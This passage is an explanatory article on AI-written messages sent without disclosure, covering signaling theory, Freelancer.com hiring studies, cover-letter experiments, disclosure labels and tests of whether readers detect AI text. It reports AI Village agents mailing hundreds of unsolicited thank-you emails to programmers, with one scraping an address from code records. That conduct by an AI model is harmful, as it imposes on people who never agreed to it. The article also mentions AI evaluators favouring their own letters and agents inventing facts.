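# Undisclosed AI-written text: whether readers can verify who wrote it, and what disclosure does to trust

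## What a written message tells its reader, and what machine writing changes

Undisclosed AI-written text is writing in which a language model generated most of the wording, but which reaches its reader under a person's name with no mention of the model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent prose on request, and people now use them for job applications, apologies, project reports and ordinary email. Readers have long treated such messages as evidence about the sender, assuming that a careful letter probably comes from a careful person. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science now study whether that inference still holds, and how trust changes when a sender discloses using a model or a reader suspects it.

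In *When Our Words Stop Sounding Human*, Allison Carmen, an author and the chief financial officer of a health centre in New York, describes an email that a colleague she had mentored sent her about a difficult meeting. The sentences were smooth and the tone was polite, and Carmen felt sure that ChatGPT had written it. She pasted the email into ChatGPT to check, and the reply was that it sounded like AI. She then told the colleague how the message had made her feel, and by her account it took months for the two to be at ease with each other again.

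Carmen may well have been right, but her evidence was weak. She felt that the prose didn't sound like the woman she knew, and she had a chatbot's opinion based only on the same prose. The article doesn't include the colleague's account of how she wrote the email.

The New York Times (2025) reported that two professors at the University of Illinois received identical emailed apologies from dozens of students accused of cheating in an introductory data science course. The professors concluded that AI had written them. The identical wording shows only that the students did not each write their own apology, but that alone gave the professors reason to doubt the apologies. They could see the problem because they had many emails to compare, whereas any one of them read alone might have seemed sincere.

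### Words, thought and responsibility

A reader in Carmen's position may want to verify three things: who chose the words, how much effort and thought went into them, and who takes responsibility for them. People tend not to separate these, because in most human writing the words, the effort and the responsibility all come from one person.

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguished the "author", who selects the sentiments and the words, from the "principal", who is "committed to what the words say". In one of his examples, an interpreter voices a speech in simultaneous translation, but the original speaker is the one committed to it. Often somebody else wrote the speech for that speaker, and the audience does not consider the arrangement fraudulent.

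Goffman's scheme doesn't treat effort separately, probably because whoever picked the words had to think about them at least a little. Language models break that link, since a one-line request can now produce a finished apology. But a sender can also spend an hour explaining to a chatbot what went wrong in a meeting and rejecting drafts until one says what she means. A reader who learns only that "AI wrote this" cannot tell how much effort the sender made.

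How much each of the three matters depends on the message. In an apology, effort is nearly all that matters. The reader of a project update mostly wants to know whether the figures are right and whom to hold to the delivery date, and cares little who phrased it. Effort still counts for something there, because a manager who has to write the update also has to find out how the project is going.

Some readers object to the mere fact that the sender didn't write the words. The investor Paul Graham, in a passage reposted by Willison (2026), wrote that an email signed by a human but written by AI "feels like being lied to". If there is a lie, it is in the signature, which Graham takes as a claim of authorship. A reader who takes a signature as a promise to stand behind the contents has far less reason to object. Much of the disagreement about AI in correspondence is about which of these a signature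 means, a question senders and readers have never had to settle.

### Why a message that is hard to fake is informative

A signal is something observable from which a reader infers something hidden, such as ability or sincerity. In *Signals, cues and meaning*, Donath (2011) contrasts lifting a 200-pound weight with wearing a wedding ring. A weak person cannot lift the weight, so lifting it is good evidence of strength. The ring is weaker evidence of marriage, because an unmarried woman can wear one to keep strangers away. Donath's general rule is that a signal is reliable when it is worth producing truthfully but too burdensome to produce falsely. A signal that takes a lot of effort or money proves nothing if honest and dishonest senders can supply it equally well, a point that economists have built into formal models since the 1970s.

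Readers also pick up things that the writer didn't mean to convey. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, calls these cues and gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp shows a wolf that it will be easy prey. In written messages, typing errors, abrupt sentences and odd word choices reveal that the writer was hurried, angry or using a second language. A model that smooths the prose removes these cues.

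*How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) uses birds to illustrate the two ways signals are kept honest. A peacock's tail is so hard to grow that only a fit bird can carry one. The badge of plumage that marks a dominant sparrow is kept honest by other sparrows, which harass or exclude a bird whose badge turns out to be misleading. Plain statements in human language work mostly like the badge, because a lie takes no more typing than the truth and the prospect of getting caught restrains the liar.

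A long, thoughtful letter used to take effort to write, and its writer faced a penalty if caught in a deception. A language model removes most of the effort. The penalty remains, but it depends on somebody noticing, and people can deny responsibility. Marsili gives the example of Donald Trump, who defended his retweet of made-up crime statistics by saying, "It wasn't from me." People can similarly blame software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their behalf. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, half-jokingly predicts that "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" will replace "the dog ate my homework" as an excuse.

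Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind. An apology is the clearest example. They start from four requirements for an effective apology: it identifies who offended and who suffered, acknowledges the incident in detail, recognises the harm, and affirms that the behaviour broke a social norm. Meeting these takes a good grasp of what happened and how it affected the other person, so the apology demonstrates understanding. It also takes effort, which people seldom put into a relationship they don't value, so the apology demonstrates care. Wojtowicz and DeDeo hold that an apology needs both, and that it fails if it is heartfelt but addresses the wrong offence, or if it is accurate but seems to have taken little effort.

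A model can supply length, detail and a considerate tone from a prompt. A specific apology still shows that somebody knew what happened, because the model wasn't there and had to be given the facts. But a sender shows understanding by explaining how what happened caused harm, and a model can write that explanation without help. An agent with access to the sender's inbox may not even need the sender to supply the facts.

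A conversation is harder to prepare than an email. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use an idea from cryptography, that a person can prove knowledge by answering questions they didn't know in advance. Teachers and job interviewers rely on the same idea. Carmen's talk with her colleague could therefore test what the email could not, no matter who had written the email.

Donath points out that honest senders also lose the use of an unreliable signal once receivers learn to ignore it. An apology that someone sat up late writing now looks much like one a machine produced in thirty seconds. This matters more for a letter of recommendation than for a birthday thank-you note. People tolerate a good deal of insincerity in "you look great" because a false compliment does little damage, and a machine-written thank-you is probably almost as harmless.

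### From spelling correction to agents that send

Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 article by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defines it as mediated communication between people in which a computational agent acts for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve communication or interpersonal goals. The definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri, which represent no other person, and software that only ranks a news feed or filters mail. The article classifies the remaining cases along several dimensions. The two that matter most to a reader are magnitude, meaning how much the AI changes the message, and autonomy, meaning how far it acts without the sender's supervision.

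| What the software does | Who chose the words | Who reads them before they go out |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | The sender | The sender |
| Suggests a word or the end of a sentence | Mostly the sender | The sender |
| Translates the sender's text | The sender in one language, the model in the other | The sender, who may be unable to judge the result |
| Drafts a message from an instruction | Mostly the model | The sender, with more or less care |
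| Drafts, then sends once the sender approves | The model | The sender, perhaps at a glance |
| Sends under a standing permission | The model | Possibly nobody |

The top three rows are AI-assisted text, in which a person mostly chose the wording and a model corrected, suggested or translated. The rows below are AI-written text. The boundary is blurry. Translation is hard to classify because the model picks every word, even though all the ideas are the sender's. A machine draft also becomes AI-assisted text at some point if the sender reworks it sentence by sentence, but nobody could say exactly when.

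People who design labels for web pages have faced the same difficulty. *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2025) proposed that websites send a machine-readable line with each page, using one of four values. According to Tom's Hardware, "none" means no AI was used, "ai-modified" means people made the material and AI altered it, "ai-originated" means AI produced it and people edited it, and "machine-generated" means little or no human involvement. A separate field names whoever reviewed the content, which sensibly separates writing from checking. The proposal came from one person and expired without becoming a standard.

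The arrangement in the bottom row of the table is already available to consumers. According to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, Claude has been able to draft and send messages from a paying user's Gmail account since August 2026. It asks for approval by default, and on company plans administrators decide whether staff may turn that off. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also describes an automatic mode on its support page. In this mode, such actions can go ahead without the user's approval unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. The page warns that the check can miss risky actions.

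An agent can even write when no person had anything to communicate. AI Village is a public experiment that gives AI agents their own computers and open-ended goals. Around Christmas 2025 the goal was "random acts of kindness". It's FOSS recounts in *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* that the agents took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. Logs that Willison published show that one agent, trying to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, got his address from the public record of his code changes. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, received a similar message and complained in *Thanks AI!* that it expressed "an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever". His complaint is almost literally true. The people who ran the experiment are responsible for the nuisance, but no one meant the thanks, so the emails barely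 fit a definition that assumes a communicator with goals of their own.

### Secretaries, speechwriters and greeting cards

People have long sent messages that others wrote for them. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence*, a 2026 post by someone who once worked alongside senior executives, describes how those executives handled their mail. They wrote some letters themselves and dictated others. For some, they gave only a directive, such as "reply warmly, decline the date", and the staff composed the letter. The staff also answered some messages in the executive's name without the executive ever seeing them. None of these replies carried a disclaimer. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives more everyday examples, such as an apology based on a template or a cover letter that a seasoned colleague writes for a job candidate.

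These precedents differ in whether they misled the reader, so they do not show that AI merely gives more people the help a secretary provides. Anyone who opens a greeting card can see that the verse came with the card, and most audiences know that politicians employ speechwriters, so neither practice misleads people about who wrote the words. The executive's correspondents may not have known who wrote to them, but they got what they mainly needed, a reply that bound the executive. The borrowed cover letter was always a deception, but the damage was limited because each one required a friend with the skill and willingness to write it.

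A language model removes that limit because its help costs almost nothing and needs no accomplice. It also removes the limit on volume, since a secretary can write only so many letters in a day. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* found that staff who drafted thousands of letters almost never invented a fact, whereas an AI agent sometimes does, and that one invented detail makes readers trust the sender's real messages a little less.

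The most important difference may be that no second person is involved. A secretary who drafted a letter had read it, so she could point out that the date was wrong or that the tone would offend, and could say afterwards what her employer had asked for. When a model drafts a letter and the sender doesn't read it, the recipient is the first person to read it. Careful senders can review the drafts themselves, but this takes time. Siegler lets agents sort his inbox but turns down the replies they draft, because he wants to know what is going out in his name and what he might be committing to. He also finds reviewing the drafts tedious, and a busier or less scrupulous person would presumably send them unread.

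### Three routes to knowing

A reader can try to tell whether a model wrote a message by examining the text, checking it for a watermark from the model's provider, or relying on someone's word.

Carmen judged from the text, and style detectors, programs that estimate from wording alone whether a model wrote something, do the same statistically. This method needs nobody's cooperation, but style doesn't reliably identify the writer, since a person can write blandly and a model can imitate a person.

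A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices, readable only with the provider's key. Detecting it requires that the provider put it there and that there is some way to check for it, but readers don't have to recognize machine writing by its style. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* mentioned in August 2026 that Claude watermarks its writing, and raised the question of whether the watermark would appear in emails Claude sends.

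Both of these routes give evidence about who chose the words, but neither can show how long the sender spent on the message or whether anyone will honour the delivery date in it. For that the reader needs disclosure, which here means any statement to the reader that the sender used AI. It can come from the sender, the writing tool (some add a "sent using" tag automatically), a platform or a third party.

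*Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* shows how much a disclosure can cover and how hard it is to word. The author first tried to record which review steps each message had gone through, but gave up because no recipient was asking about that. The labels now answer the simpler question "whose words are these?" One marks the sender's own words, polished and sent by an agent. Another marks the agent's words, written under the sender's direction. In the version the post discusses, this second label also says that the sender reads every reply, which concerns responsibility as well as authorship. A sender who is in doubt is supposed to claim less. Messages that the sender writes and sends by hand carry no label, and these include AI drafts that the sender has edited "until the words are mine", a point that only the sender can judge.

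A disclosure can inform readers about authorship, effort and responsibility, but its reliability depends on the sender's honesty. Zhu and Molnar point out that senders who expect readers to think less of them for using AI have a motive to conceal it.

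## Economic models of writing as a signal, and the hiring data that test them

When senders conceal that they used AI, readers have to decide how much they can still infer about the sender from a well-written message. Economists had a theory of this long before chatbots. They have tested it mostly on job applications, because employers read many letters from strangers and researchers can see which applicants heard back.

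### Spence's model with numbers

Michael Spence published the signaling model in 1973, with education as the signal. It can explain why someone would study for a degree in a field she is unlikely to work in. Employers can't see ability, but if able people find a degree easier to get, holding one is evidence of ability even when the course taught nothing useful. A cover letter can work the same way if able applicants find a good one easier to write.

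Suppose a callback, meaning an invitation to talk further, is worth 4 units of effort to any applicant. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant 2 units, because she understands the job and knows which of her projects to mention. It takes a weak applicant 6, because he has to work all this out first. If the employer calls back all applicants who send a tailored letter and no others, the able applicant gains 2 by writing one, while the weak applicant would lose 2 and so doesn't write one. The employer therefore calls back only the able applicants, without having observed anyone's ability.

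Now suppose AI cuts both costs to 1. Each applicant then gains 3 by sending a tailored letter, so both send one, and the employer learns nothing from the letters.

| Cost of a tailored letter (able, weak) | Able applicant's gain | Weak applicant's gain | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6, no AI | 2 | −2 | Only the able |
| 1 and 3, AI halves both | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 1 and 1, AI equalises them | 3 | 3 | Both |

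The letter is informative only if the value of the callback lies between the two applicants' costs. The middle row therefore fails too, even though the weak applicant's cost is still three times the strong applicant's. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that a signal keeps some of its power when AI halves both costs, but only for smaller rewards. At costs of 1 and 3, a tailored letter would still separate strong applicants from weak ones for a callback worth 2. So if AI lowers the costs of a signal without making them equal for everyone, the signal fails first where the stakes are high.

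The original arrangement also had a drawback, since the able applicant spent 2 on a letter that did nothing for the employer except identify her. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, citing Spence, accept that people may sometimes be better off when AI destroys a signal like this, depending on what replaces it.

The example also assumes that people who are good at the job are good at writing about it. A capable programmer working in her second language might face a cost of 6, and the employer would then mistake her for a weak applicant.

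### When the hidden fact is an intention

In Spence's model, applicants differ in how much effort the letter takes. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's, the effort is the same for everyone, but some people want the result more. Say a tailored letter takes any applicant 3 units of effort, and a callback is worth 4 units to someone who really wants this job and 2 to someone who is applying everywhere. Only the keen applicant writes the letter, so it is evidence of interest rather than skill.

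Effortful writing can serve as a "mental proof" of intentions because the reader infers that the writer must have valued the outcome more than the cost of writing. If AI lowers that cost to 1, applicants who are applying everywhere will also write tailored letters, so a tailored letter will no longer prove that its writer especially wants the job.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think mental effort was an unusually good basis for such proofs because nobody can acquire more of it. Some people have more money than others, but everyone's attention is limited, so an hour of thought was a sacrifice for anyone. One of their examples is the cold email to a company, which used to show that the sender had researched the firm. Now, for all the recipient knows, the sender had a model write similar emails to many other firms. Another example is the crisis hotline, where part of the comfort in a volunteer's reply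 is that someone listened. A person who suspects that the volunteer pasted their message into a chatbot may conclude that nobody listened.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue from theory and offer no new data, but their argument predicts that readers will give careful writing less weight once they know that anyone can produce it with little effort.

### Five million letters on Freelancer.com

The best test so far comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs, such as building a web page, and workers from around the world bid for them. Each bid includes a price and a short cover letter. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Anaïs Galdin, an economist who has studied the site, says employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so "it's really hard to figure out who is good and who is bad."

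On April 19, 2023, the site introduced a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it. Employers could not see who had access or which letters the tool had written, but researchers later could. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 5 million letters that workers sent between January and September 2023 for jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

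They measured tailoring, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much a letter's distinctive words overlapped with the job post's. This is crude, since a letter could score well by copying the job post's wording. But before the tool arrived, employers seemed to respond to whatever this measure captures. A letter one standard deviation more tailored than average had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

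Cui and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to estimate the tool's effect on the letters. From the change in tailoring among workers with access, they subtracted the change among workers without it, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 five weeks earlier complicates the comparison, because the two groups may have adopted it at different rates. The researchers assume that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month.

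Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Workers with access wrote many letters without using the tool, so the estimated effect of using it was far larger, at 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent generic letters improved the most, as they would if AI were closing the gap between the two costs in Spence's model. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but this estimate did not hold up when the researchers relaxed their assumptions, and they call it only suggestive.

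After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The fall began in the first month and lasted through the period studied. It was about 51% among employers who had hired on the site before and 29% among those who had not, presumably because the experienced employers had a better idea of what applications used to look like.

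Unlike the effect on tailoring, the 52% figure comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, with no control group of unaffected employers. The site's own tool, GPT-4 and publicity about ChatGPT could all have contributed. Which of them contributed most hardly matters for understanding how readers respond to writing that takes little effort to produce.

Employers also gave less weight to tailoring in letters that workers had written without the tool. The correlation fell by 36% for these letters, compared with 70% for letters the tool had written. This is probably partly because other people's shortcuts hurt honest writers, as Donath's account of unreliable signals would predict. But some of those workers may have been using ChatGPT, which the researchers couldn't observe.

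As employers relied less on letters, they relied more on work histories. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%. The correlation between reputation and final offers did not detectably change. Unlike a letter, which a model can write in seconds, a record of completed jobs takes months to build. The shift hurts newcomers, who have no record and can no longer make up for it with a good letter.

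Cui and colleagues detected no change in overall hiring or wages. Interview, hiring and job completion rates stayed about the same, as did average and winning bids. Employers seem to have made up for the loss of one source of information by relying on another. But conditions on Freelancer.com favour this, because employers can see detailed reviews of nearly everyone and the site limits how many bids a worker can send, while a university admissions office has neither advantage. The data cover only about five months after the launch, and the researchers regard the finding as preliminary.

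Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of generating them, so most had little or no editing. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Employers may still have noticed effort after it moved from writing to revising. But workers could equally have taken more trouble over jobs that suited them, and Cui and colleagues warn against treating the link as causal.

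### A simulated market without letters

Hiring rates can hold steady even if employers are choosing less suitable workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines this possibility using the same website and largely the same events as the other study, so it is not independent confirmation. It covers coding jobs and uses a language model to rate how well each letter addressed the job post. Before language models spread, a letter rated one standard deviation higher helped a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their applications wrote better-rated letters and were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, the rating no longer predicted completion, and among letters written with the site's own tool, the better-rated ones had taken less time.

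Galdin and Silbert then built a structural model, a set of equations describing how workers and employers choose, and fitted it to data from before language models arrived. In the model, able workers find it easier to put effort into letters, as in Spence's model. They used it to simulate a market in which letters carry no information and employers see only prices and characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, and the share of jobs filled falls by 1.5%.

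Price competition accounts for much of this. In the model, able workers tend to have higher costs of doing the job, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they struggle to compete when employers can see little besides price. Employers hire weaker workers but pay them less and come out very slightly ahead, while workers as a group are worse off.

The simulation is an extreme case because it removes letters altogether. On the real site, the link between tailoring and callbacks remained about half as strong as before, so the simulated changes in hiring and wages do not contradict the steady figures that Cui and colleagues found. Galdin and Silbert also never tested anyone's programming. They inferred ability from a worker's asking price and the effort she put into the letter, using the model's assumption that abler workers find effort easier. An excellent programmer who hates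 writing would probably count as a weak one. Their evidence that effort predicted completed jobs gives the assumption some support, but the 19% and 14% figures apply to the kind of ability that shows up in letters, and the simulation is bound to find that removing letters hurts people who have it.

The same caution applies to their estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, employers who switched from letters to work histories replaced a fairly good guide to ability with a poor one. But reputation might still be a decent guide to qualities that letters never showed, such as whether the person answers messages.

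### Experiments in which researchers knew who was able

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided the problem by recruiting people whose experience they already knew. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write pitches, either for jobs in data science and consulting or for start-ups in retail and education. Everyone wrote one pitch in a field they had worked in and one in a field they hadn't, then revised both with ChatGPT available. The researchers then asked 801 people with hiring or investing experience to estimate how likely each writer was to have a background in the field. These evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

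The pitches written with ChatGPT got slightly higher ratings and were more alike. On average, evaluators put the chance that a writer was experienced at 45% with or without AI (the true figure was about half). But they were less able to tell which writers were experienced when writers used AI. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%.

The effect is modest, and how clearly it shows depends on the measure. Evaluators' uncertainty rose by 4%, while the 9% figure comes from analysing their errors on a logarithmic scale. Their average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Evaluators weren't good at spotting expertise even without ChatGPT, so they had limited accuracy to lose.

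*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Netherlands that was closer to a real application. The researchers gave 137 students an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC, and let some of them use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment. Letters written with ChatGPT scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, though with so few students the difference is only marginally significant. The weakest letters gained most, so the gap between weak and strong letters narrowed, as it did in the Freelancer.com data.

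The better grades didn't bring more interviews. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings, but the recruiters cared more about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. Students asked for help with the motivation section in nearly three-quarters of their conversations with ChatGPT, but this had little effect. ChatGPT had no information about why they wanted the job unless they provided it, but a better model could invent a convincing reason. The students had GPT-3.5, the free version in spring 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so the motivation section may not stay hard to fake.

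Abbas Nejad and colleagues ran a follow-up with 401 recruiters. When told which letters had involved ChatGPT, recruiters rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more willing to interview those applicants. They evidently found this information useful, at least for choosing among strong candidates, which gives some idea of what employers lose when AI use is hidden.

### Capable people who write badly

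Letters written before AI were a bad guide to some applicants' ability, although the argument so far has treated them as a good guide that AI made less reliable. The programmer writing in her second language, whose letter cost her 6, was losing callbacks to people who could do the job no better. If AI cuts her cost to 1, an employer who had underestimated her can judge her more accurately.

Cowgill and colleagues found evidence of this in their experiment. In their model, AI can make screening harder or easier, depending on whether it improves experts' pitches more or less than everyone else's. If non-experts gain a little more, the pitches become more alike and evaluators struggle to tell who is an expert, but if experts gain much more, the pitches differ more and evaluators can tell more easily.

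ChatGPT helped non-experts more among writers from English-speaking countries, but it helped experts more among writers from other countries, such as Poland, Mexico and South Korea. The researchers suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms even if her general English is weak, so she can guide ChatGPT and recognise a bad answer, which a non-expert with the same English cannot do. On one measure, evaluators' errors rose by roughly a sixth for writers from English-speaking countries and fell by roughly a sixth for the others. On the other measure, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. This result comes from a subgroup within one experiment and needs repeating, but it is a counterexample to the claim that AI simply destroys information.

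An earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton supports a milder version of the point. Before chatbots could write applications for people, they gave job-seekers on an online labour platform a tool that corrected their writing. Cui and colleagues report that the tool helped more people find work and left employers no less satisfied with the people they hired. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain results like this by separating clarity from signalling. Fixing an applicant's grammar makes her qualifications easier for an employer to see, whereas generating the whole letter can make her appear to have qualifications she lacks. Only about a fifth of the job-seekers came from English-speaking countries, so many of them probably had much to gain from clearer writing.

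In the same market, AI can remove an unfair disadvantage for capable people who write badly and also hide the weaknesses of people who are bad at the job. Which effect is larger depends on who is applying, so the balance on Freelancer.com may not hold elsewhere. It also depends on how applicants use the model. Someone who drafts her own letter and has a model fix the English still has to know what she is talking about.

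### Signals that are harder to fake

An able applicant whose letter now looks like everyone else's can stand out by doing more than the others are willing to do. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that this can still let employers learn how able each applicant is, but it takes more effort from able applicants than it did before AI.

In the earlier example, suppose AI cuts the cost of a tailored letter to 1 for the able applicant and 1.5 for the weak one, who has to do more work on the draft. One letter no longer separates them. The able applicant could instead send three letters' worth of material by adding a sample of work and a plan for the project. That would cost her 3, but it would cost the weak applicant 4.5, which is more than the callback is worth to him, so he wouldn't try. The employer could tell them apart again, but the able applicant would spend 3 instead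 of the original 2, even though AI halved the cost of each letter.

In Vaccari's model, the extra effort applicants make to stand out can exceed the effort AI saves, leaving people worse off even though the employer learns exactly what it did before. But if employers think well enough of anyone who sends the standard letter, able applicants may decide that standing out isn't worth the effort, and then all applicants look the same.

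Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the tool's letters within a minute, so they did not respond by doing more. They may not have had time to adjust, because the data run only to September 2023.

Employers' other option is to rely on evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. More of this evidence should usually give employers more information, but Vaccari finds that it can also give them less, because of how the company selling the AI responds. When employers can tell applicants apart, the company makes its money from able applicants, who buy AI to help them produce the extra material. If employers offer longer work trials, able applicants can prove themselves there and need less AI. The company may then earn more by redesigning its product and prices for weak applicants who want to pass as able, and employers can end up knowing less than before.

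This mathematical result has no data behind it yet, and it depends on a single seller that can choose its customers. Vaccari finds that when several companies sell the same technology, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running it, and signals can then reveal ability fully. If the trials are long enough to deter bluffing on their own, able applicants don't need the extra writing. In practice, the result suggests only that an employer who adds a little verification should check whether it helped.

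Evaluators seem to want such evidence. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, they said they would pay about $2 more per pitch (an increase of 6% to 9%) for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT, though they didn't have to pay anything. When the researchers asked which kind of evidence people would prefer in hiring, people most often chose an interview.

Interviews take up a lot of staff time, but AI interviewers may reduce it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters still made the decisions, and AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention than human interviews. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to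 replace the cover letter with a conversation. However, applicants on a remote call may also have a chatbot open, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo list the technical interview among the signals that AI weakens.

Having AI read the letters as well is a less promising remedy. *Labor Market Signals* reports that ChatGPT gave higher grades to letters it had helped write, without being told which those were. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) tested 5,500 letters written by eleven models, nine of which also acted as judges, and found that an applicant's score depended partly on which model had written the letter.

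### From job applications to everyday messages

Most messages are not job applications, and nobody has run a study like the Freelancer.com one on condolence notes or project updates. The signaling argument applies most directly to people who write to strangers, to ask a professor for advice or a company for a job, because they are in nearly the same position as the Freelancer.com applicants.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that mental proofs matter most when people can gain by deceiving others and have no other way to establish that they are trustworthy. One of their examples is a student in a country without a working system of accreditation, whose thoughtful email might once have persuaded a busy professor to help because it showed ability and motivation. A student at a well-known university can rely on the university's name instead. When emails no longer show these qualities, the student without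 a recognized credential is harmed, much as newcomers to Freelancer.com were.

When the sender and reader know each other, the reader already has something like a reputation score. A manager who has worked with someone for two years doesn't judge her competence by the prose of her Friday update. It also does no harm if everyone's updates start to sound the same, because the manager doesn't have to rank them. An employer choosing one applicant out of fifty does have to rank them, and needs differences in their writing to help do it.

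A shared history is less useful for judging intentions than for judging skill. Someone who wrote good code last year can almost certainly still write it, but his being considerate last year doesn't show whether he is sorry about what he said on Tuesday, and the person he said it to can't look that up. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that an apology has to be convincing at a moment when trust is low, even between close friends. The steady hiring rates on Freelancer.com are therefore weak evidence that personal relationships will adjust as smoothly. Employers had another source of information, while a hurt friend may have only the apology and whatever the sender does next.

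Friends and colleagues may also be slower than employers to discount what they read. An employer who gets fifty letters that are all suddenly excellent will almost certainly notice the change. A friend sees one message at a time, and Zhu and Molnar found that readers who haven't been reminded about AI don't suspect it. The sender of a machine-written apology therefore still gets credit for writing it until the reader finds out. Discovery does more harm between friends, because the sender may have to explain himself to someone he will see again, while a freelancer who is caught loses only one of the many jobs he bid for.

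The counter-case also applies to personal messages. Some people care a great deal but write badly, or write curtly in a language they learned late, and their friends and colleagues have misread them for years. A model can help such a person say what she means, though her reader still can't tell how much thought she put into the message.

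## Tests of whether people can recognise AI-written text

Readers' ability to recognise AI writing partly determines how long a machine-written message passes for the sender's own work. Researchers usually test this ability by showing people a mixture of human and AI texts and asking which is which. Guessing gets half of them right, and for some years most people seemed able to do little better.

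The best-known result is from 2023, when Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked people to judge whether a human or AI had written profiles of the kind found on OkCupid, Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, according to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), and did about equally badly on all three types of profile. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that the study had 4,600 participants across six experiments.

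The participants tended to agree with one another rather than choose at random, because they relied on the same cues. They took correct grammar, first-person pronouns, mentions of family and a conversational tone as signs of a human writer, but none of these was reliable. Hancock worried that someone could exploit such beliefs to make a model's writing seem "more human than human".

### Two studies in which readers did well

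Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid five people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, in batches of 60, and judge whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Half the articles came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. A model wrote the other half, each from the headline and subtitle of one of the published articles. Most articles were 500 to 1,000 words long. The five readers worked mainly as editors, proofreaders and writers, and used chatbots for writing daily or weekly. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

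Four other people, who had never used a language model or didn't use one for writing, judged the first batch. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI, so they did roughly as well as random guessing. They were nearly as confident as the experts, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

The majority vote hides large differences among the experts. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that came out during the study, and none of the articles that o1-pro wrote under instructions to evade detection. Another flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included Claude's work. Across all 300 articles, the average expert caught about 87% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged between 5% and 6% of the human ones. Most people read without a panel, and the average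 expert's accuracy, though still impressive, was well short of the panel's.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also found high accuracy, averaging 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages, including news, student essays, tweets and Wikipedia articles. Their 19 readers were native speakers who studied or worked in natural language processing, the field that produces language models. The researchers left out ordinary readers because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability. Many of the datasets had only one reader, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, so the average depends heavily on which datasets they included.

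### Studies in which they did badly

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate fragments of news on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. They gave human and AI texts almost identical ratings. This was true for all six models tested, including small ones with freely available weights.

Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell AI-written text from human writing, which is probably too strong. About 98% of the texts came from machines, a proportion the participants didn't know. If the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because if each person judged at least five texts, as the researchers state, there should be more than 5,000 judgments.

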